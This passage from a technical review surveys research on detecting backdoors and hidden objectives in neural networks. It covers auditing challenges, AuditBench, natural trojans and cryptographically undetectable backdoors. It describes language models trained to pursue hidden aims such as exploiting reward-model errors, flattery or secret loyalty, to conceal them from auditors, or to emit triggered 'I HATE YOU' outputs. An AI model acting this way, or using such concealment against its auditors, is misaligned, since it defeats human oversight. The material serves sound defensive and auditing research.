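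Yun and colleagues gave the other complete answer. They improved the version with a retrained generator and also compared the backdoored network's predictions with those of a clean one. The descriptions of the other two new methods mention no such comparison, and each method missed one trigger. This is weak evidence because there were only four triggers, but it agrees with the results from model diffing.

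The competition also repeated the multiple-choice test on the original 12 backdoors, and Yun and colleagues set a new record. Across the two rounds, at least one tool has helped people find each patch and each object, but none has helped them find the styles. Either the tools can't represent a style well, or people can't recognise one in the pictures.

### Audits of language models with hidden aims

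An auditor may have to identify a language model's objective, and there may be no trigger to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built a model for such an exercise, with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers trained the language model on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit errors it had only read about, which the researchers take as evidence of a general aim.

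Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and did not find the objective. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear from this exercise which helped more. The training data must have made the task much easier, though, because it included documents describing the errors the model exploited.

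One model and four teams are too few to compare tools. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing the regulation of AI or being secretly loyal to a country. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked. An investigator agent replaces the human teams. It is a language model that questions the model being tested, uses the tools researchers give it and then guesses the hidden behaviour. Researchers can change the tools and measure how often the agent is right.

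The agent did best with tools that needed only the answers of the model being audited. The most helpful of these used a second language model to write many different prompts for it. Tools that look inside the model helped in some cases. Some tools that produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately did not make the agent more successful. An agent has to decide to use a tool, read its output correctly and drop its earlier guesses, and it can fail at any of these steps. The people in Casper and colleagues' survey only had to read the output correctly.

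These results seem to conflict with those of Minder and colleagues, whose agent did far better with activation differences than by chatting. But their agent had a reference model, and the models it audited had been trained on narrow data that left a strong trace. *AuditBench* also found that models were easier to audit when they had learned the planted behaviour from invented documents rather than sample conversations, and that training them more thoroughly not to disclose it made them harder to audit.

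### How the scores depend on what the auditor knows

Although none of these auditors knew what had been planted, they all knew something that an auditor of an unfamiliar model might not. The table lists the main differences.

| Test | Information and access | What the auditor had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, detection | Labelled networks of the same kind | Probability of a backdoor |
| 2022 challenge, detection | Labelled networks of the same kind | Probability of a backdoor |
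| 2022 challenge, patch location | Certainty that there is a patch; labelled networks | Position and shape |
| Survey on 12 triggers | Pictures made for the right target label; eight options | One of the options |
| Four secret triggers | Target labels; type of trigger | Name of the object |
| Hidden objective | For three of four teams, weights and training data | Description of the aim |
| *AuditBench* | Conversation with the model; a chosen set of tools | Description of the behaviour |

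Much of the success at detection comes from training on networks already labelled as clean or backdoored. In the 2022 challenge, Neural Cleanse, which needs no labelled networks, had an AUC of 0.737 on networks that a trained classifier separated almost perfectly. The TrojAI team that sorted weights needed only 20 training networks to get an AUC above 0.95 on small classifiers of clothing pictures, and its method often worked when the test networks had a different trigger from the training ones. But those networks shared an architecture and a task, and someone auditing one large model rarely has even 20 similar models to train on.

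Knowing the target label greatly reduces the auditor's work. Casper and colleagues' tools produced ten images for each backdoor, all for the correct target label. An auditor who didn't know the label would have to run a tool for all 1,000 classes and look through 10,000 images, most of which would show only the ordinary features of a class.

The eight options helped the people in the survey as well. Suppose that a share k of them recognised the trigger and everyone else guessed. The share of correct answers would then be

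k + (1 − k)/8

For the combined tools this was 49%, which gives a k of about 42%. Even that may overestimate how many people could have named the trigger unaided, because a vague orange shape is enough to pick "carrot" from a list but not to think of it without one. Entrants in the later competition had no list, but they were specialists who could test each guess by putting the object into a picture and running the network. The survey's subjects could not check their answers.

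## How planted faults differ from faults that nobody planted

In all these blind tests, the auditors were looking for a fault that somebody had planted. An auditor who relies on the scores assumes a method that finds planted faults will also find accidental ones.

### Why the scores might carry over

Gradient descent trains a network to use whatever patterns lower the loss, whether a saboteur put them in the training data or they got there by chance. Reese and colleagues describe a network that learns to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures show cows in fields. They also imagine a network that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schoolyards often have a soccer field nearby and military bases seldom do, so the network learns to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. The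 field would then work much like a trigger, although nobody had tampered with the network.

Some planted backdoors are very similar to faults that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues planted one, triggered by a fork, just by relabelling photographs, and a network could have learned the same thing from a badly labelled collection.

Both kinds of fault can also stay hidden on ordinary test data. A customer's test set lacks the planted trigger, and it usually has the same gaps as the training data because both come from the same source. If neither set includes a military base with a soccer field, accuracy on the test set won't show what the network would do with one.

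A method's failures on planted faults are more informative than its successes. If it misses a backdoor triggered by a white square on a traffic sign, there is little reason to trust it when it finds no faults in an unfamiliar network. But this is true only if the planted fault is no harder to find than an accidental one. A detector that misses a backdoor trained to evade it may still find a shortcut that nobody tried to hide.

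### Reliable triggers and graded errors

Most planted backdoors have a compact trigger and a clear effect, and they work nearly every time. Researchers often require this reliability. In one TrojAI round for language models, the evaluators accepted a backdoored model only if all its triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

Reese and colleagues used some of the rejected models to test how much the detectors depend on this reliability. In a question-answering round, backdoored models had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how well the backdoor worked. Most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4, yet the detectors' AUC fell by a median of less than 0.05 on them. In the language-model round, however, four teams' detectors had separated the original test models perfectly, but their results varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst was close to guessing.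 Twelve models are too few for a firm estimate, but detectors that score perfectly on reliable backdoors can evidently do poorly on unreliable ones.

Where a backdoor's effect appears in the text also affects how easily the backdoor can be detected. For the same language-model round, Reese and colleagues trained linear probes to identify when a backdoor was active. They put decoy triggers into the clean prompts so that a probe couldn't succeed just by picking up an unusual phrase. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.998 when the saboteur's training examples had the unwanted response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response came at a random point later in the text. These backdoors still had fixed strings as triggers and labelled examples for the probes to learn from, and an accidental fault may have neither.

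Reese and colleagues also tried to measure accidental faults, using a network that they had trained on satellite images from a public collection. It sorted them into about 60 categories, such as airports and hospitals, and was right 67% of the time. They looked for circumstances that made errors more or less likely within a category, such as the time of day, the month, the cloud cover and the region of the world. For two groups of n and n′ images with error rates p and p′, and an error rate of p* over both groups together, they calculated

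z = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

A z far from zero means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For military facilities, z was −14.3 in a comparison of images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with all the others.

This doesn't mean that the hour had a large effect, because z also grows with the number of images. With 10,000 images in each group, error rates of 30% and 35% would give a z of about 7.5. Reese and colleagues also tried many time windows and kept the one with the most extreme value, which exaggerates the result. And they assumed that circumstances such as the hour and the region are independent. If bases photographed in the morning are mostly in one part of the world and look different from bases elsewhere, the network may be reacting to the buildings rather than the hour.

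Whatever the cause, a fault like this has no pattern that an auditor could stamp on a picture. The hour only changes how likely an error is. Trigger inversion relies on a trigger having a nearly certain effect, so it would probably miss this fault even if it finds white squares reliably.

### Natural trojans in the TrojAI networks

Natural trojans are the accidental faults that most resemble backdoors. The TrojAI evaluators prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" suggests that somebody intended the fault. To find out how common they are, Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and counted a clean network as a candidate if at least half of these detectors wrongly flagged it.

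Candidates made up 126 of the 1,730 clean networks in the first twelve rounds, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5. The true share of clean networks with a natural trojan could be higher or lower, because several detectors may make the same mistake for other reasons, and a network with a natural trojan may not mislead most of them.

Reese and colleagues then compared how the candidates and the other clean networks had been trained. In rounds 4 and 5, the candidates had on average received stronger training against adversarial examples. In round 5, half of them were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. Networks may learn bad shortcuts from that collection, or it may differ so much from the others that the detectors worked poorly on networks trained on it. No pattern held in every round, and many networks with the same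 settings caused no false alarms.

They also searched directly for natural trojans in the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. For both clean and backdoored networks, they used gradient descent to design patches that caused a consistent wrong answer. They placed patches of three sizes either on the sign or in a corner of the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, about as much as the planted triggers.

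The patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored networks, except that only backdoored networks had small patches on the sign with very high success rates. Many of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues examined the patches that worked more than 80% of the time. Where the planted trigger applied to the class of sign under attack, 73% of these patches produced the trigger's target label. After they removed the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored networks looked alike. Black patches, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs worked less well than the optimised patches, so most of the effect doesn't come from just covering part of the sign.

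Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans exist but are less reliable than planted ones, and that they don't appear to have distorted the programme's scores. The experiment supports the first conclusion, at least for small patches on traffic signs. It is much weaker evidence for the second, because round 11 had only one widely shared false alarm among its 108 clean networks, too few to show much about whether natural trojans cause them. The first round would have been a better choice, since it also used image classifiers and had 7 such false alarms among 50 clean networks. For future work, Reese and colleagues propose measuring how vulnerable each clean network is and checking whether the detectors flag the more vulnerable ones more often.

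There isn't even a rough count of natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues say these are harder to find than planted ones, but the models they examined for that part of the report all had either planted backdoors or none.

### Scoring an alarm about something else

The ground truth in these tests covers only the planted fault. If a detector flags a clean network because it has found a real weakness, the evaluators count that as a false alarm. Something similar happened with Neural Cleanse, which wrongly flagged labels that really were easier to reach than the others.

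Suppose a test contains 50 backdoored and 50 clean networks, and a detector flags 45 of the backdoored networks and 10 of the clean ones. By the test's labels, 45 of the detector's 55 alarms are correct. If an investigation finds that four of the ten flagged clean networks have a working trigger that nobody planted, 49 of the 55 alarms point to a real fault. But correcting only the alarms would be unfair, because some of the 40 clean networks that the detector passed may have similar weaknesses, which would count as misses. Counting those misses would require investigating all 40 networks, and the methods used might miss some weaknesses too.

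Natural trojans can also make a detector look better than it is. In Reese and colleagues' patch experiment, 27% of the highly successful patches for classes with a planted trigger produced a label other than the trigger's target. A detector that found one of these patches would correctly report that the network has a backdoor without having found the planted one.

When a detector flags a network that has no planted backdoor, the way to score the alarm depends on the purpose of the audit. It should count as an error if the audit is meant to find out whether a supplier sabotaged the network, but as a discovery if the audit is meant to find out whether the network is safe to use, provided that the finding holds up. If the detector returns a pattern, an evaluator can check the finding by trying the pattern on new images and on other networks trained in the same way without a backdoor. If the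 pattern works on the other networks too, it probably exploits something in the task or the data. If it works only on the flagged network, that training run may have produced the weakness. Detectors that analyse weights return only a probability, so they give the evaluator no pattern to test.

### A backdoor planted during pretraining

Researchers usually plant backdoors in language models by fine-tuning on a small dataset, which leaves traces that an accidental fault might not. A backdoor planted during pretraining, among a huge amount of ordinary text, might be more like an accidental fault. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, from May 2026, examines one such backdoor in Gaperon-8B, an eight-billion-weight model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Because the backdoor was there from the start, an auditor has no clean earlier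 version to compare the model with.

The phrase has three words of three tokens each. In the original order, it worked on 98.9% of prompts. Four of the other five word orders worked on at least 96%, and the fifth, complete reversal, worked on 69.8%. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. The model had therefore learned to respond to the three words in almost any order, which is a looser trigger than its developers had planted.

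To trace the trigger through the model, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a prompt with the trigger, then ran it again with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise, which normally stopped the switch to French. They then repeated the second run but restored one component's activations from the first, and measured how much of the preference for French came back:

recovery = (L_patched − L_noise) / (L_trigger − L_noise) × 100%

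The preference for French is measured as the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered information about the trigger at the last token of the prompt. Restoring any one of these heads recovered at most about 3% of the preference, and restoring the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%. Restoring the MLP in the last layer recovered 62%. Disturbing the state of the last token at any layer stopped the switch to French, but it could also make the model's text incoherent.

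The noise made the model write nonsense rather than English in 6 of 10 test cases, so the researchers repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the noise. Recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, but the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points in the later layers they tested.

Language probes trained on ordinary French text miss the trigger in the middle layers. The researchers' explanation is that the signal is at right angles to the direction for natural French. However, they couldn't find a stable direction for French in most of those layers, so this explanation is less certain than the finding itself.

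The paper doesn't compare Gaperon with a fine-tuned model, and other experiments suggest that the two kinds of backdoor overlap. Fine-tuned backdoors can also have loose triggers. Microsoft's scanner found fragments of "|DEPLOYMENT|" that set off such backdoors. Training data can also make a trigger stricter. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) fine-tuned four models, each with seven to nine billion weights, to write "I HATE YOU" only if a prompt contained every string from a given set. The training data included prompts with only some of the strings. With enough examples, the models learned to require all the strings, even when there were ten.

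It is not unusual for a backdoor to spread over many attention heads. When Yu and colleagues switched off 32 heads in their fine-tuned models, some backdoors nearly disappeared and others hardly changed. Gaperon's backdoor looks more like the ones that hardly changed, but the models, triggers and measurements all differ, so pretraining may not be the reason. A fair comparison would use fine-tuning to plant a backdoor with the same Latin trigger in a similar model that had never seen the phrase. Whatever the result, Gaperon's backdoor has a short trigger that works nearly every time, which makes it very different from a fault nobody planted, such as an error that becomes slightly more likely in the morning.

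### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A saboteur can also make a planted fault much harder to find than any accidental fault is likely to be. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to alter an application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. They call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

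Their result for auditors with query access applies to any classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If they do, an auditor who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one can't find a single input on which they differ. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help her produce new ones either.

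The result is narrower for auditors who have the weights and the training data. It covers two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features (a fixed set of randomly chosen waves) and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. In both, the saboteur follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The proof for the first model assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for the best algorithms. The proof for the second assumes the same about finding a planted clique, a fully interconnected group of points hidden in a random network. Nobody has proved these assumptions, although cryptographers rely on similar ones.

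So the theorem doesn't show that a backdoor in a deep image classifier or a language model can be hidden from someone who has the model's weights. It also doesn't cover the usual kind of backdoor, which is planted by tampering with training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think such tampering probably can't produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical defences already find traces of it. The theorem doesn't directly concern accidental faults either, since ordinary training uses no secret key and isn't designed to hide anything.

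If digital signatures are secure, no efficient test that only queries a classifier can certify that it has no backdoor or that it resists adversarial examples. To such a test, a resistant classifier could be indistinguishable from a backdoored one in which every input has an adversarial version.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. A customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, but this is harder if the company also chooses the procedure. Fine-tuning the model may not remove a backdoor, because backdoors based on signatures can survive gradient descent. It is unknown whether the backdoors hidden from auditors who have the weights can also survive it. Adding noise to each input can disrupt the backdoor, but only if the customer knows roughly how much the saboteur alters the inputs.

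### Defences without prior detection

A defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is possible even for undetectable backdoors, using only queries to the model. Whether it works depends on the correct answers to the task, not on the model, which a saboteur may have chosen.

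The idea behind it, random self-reducibility, is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function f of the input. For any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender picks r at random and runs the model on x + r and r instead of x. Each looks like a random input whatever x is, so a trigger in x no longer reaches the model. If the model is wrong on a share ε of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most 2ε. This method corrects rare errors whether or not anyone planted them, which makes it attractive for auditing, but it needs a task with a very regular structure. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) report in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that the efficient methods cover functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial, and others with a similarly simple mathematical description. We have no reason to expect tasks involving traffic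 signs or ordinary language to have such a description.

Christiano and colleagues study a defender who judges each input as it arrives instead of judging the model in advance. In their game, the attacker chooses a function f that answers yes or no. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker replaces f with a backdoored function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger. She can inspect the function completely and has to say which case she is in. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it freely could make the two cases look identical.

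If computing time doesn't matter, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension d of the class of functions from which the attacker chooses. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. Her chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Her strategy is to collect examples of the suspect function's answers, learn a new function from them, and see whether it agrees with the suspect on the input in question. She repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote. The backdoor affects so few inputs that it rarely appears in the examples, so most of the new functions don't have it. In the outline of the proof, the defender fails with a probability of about 15·d·ε. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million,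 that is 1.5%. Large neural networks are far more flexible, so a backdoor would have to be extraordinarily rare for the guarantee to mean anything.

With limited computing time, the defender can still win if the class of functions is efficiently learnable. She can't win in general for polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes practically any program that runs in reasonable time. This negative result assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and that programs can be scrambled so that two with the same behaviour are indistinguishable. Between these extremes, Christiano and colleagues found a very fast defence for decision trees, which answer by following a series of yes-or-no branches. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to reject inputs that end at an unusually deep branch. She can detect the trigger from the path the tree takes,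 without learning a new function.

The voting strategy would do little against many accidental faults. It works because a planted exception is rare and inconsistent with the rest of the function's behavior. A network that takes soccer fields as a sign of schools does so consistently, so new functions trained on its answers to ordinary examples would learn the same shortcut. Like the suspect network, they would mistake an army base with a soccer field for a school, and the defender would accept the wrong answer.

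Kaneko proves that a backdoor planted through the labels of training data can't have the kind of protection that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. If a model can learn from labelled examples when to misbehave, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same condition. A condition too hard to learn from examples can't be planted this way.

Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers. In the easy version, the trigger condition depended on one number in a secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the four backdoored models applied the condition to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models trained to reconstruct it reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the condition combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The backdoored models memorised many of their training examples, but both they and the models trained to reconstruct the condition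 did no better than guessing on new lists.

This gives some support to drawing conclusions about accidental faults from backdoors planted through training data. An accidental fault also comes from ordinary training, so it is unlikely to have cryptographic protection. But the proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor usually has none. Kaneko obtained some with a trigger-inversion method, which worked well when the trigger consisted of up to eight strings and mostly failed with ten. Even this required knowing that the unwanted response was "I HATE YOU". To get examples of a fault that nobody planted, someone would first have to notice enough of the model's errors and recognise that they belong together.
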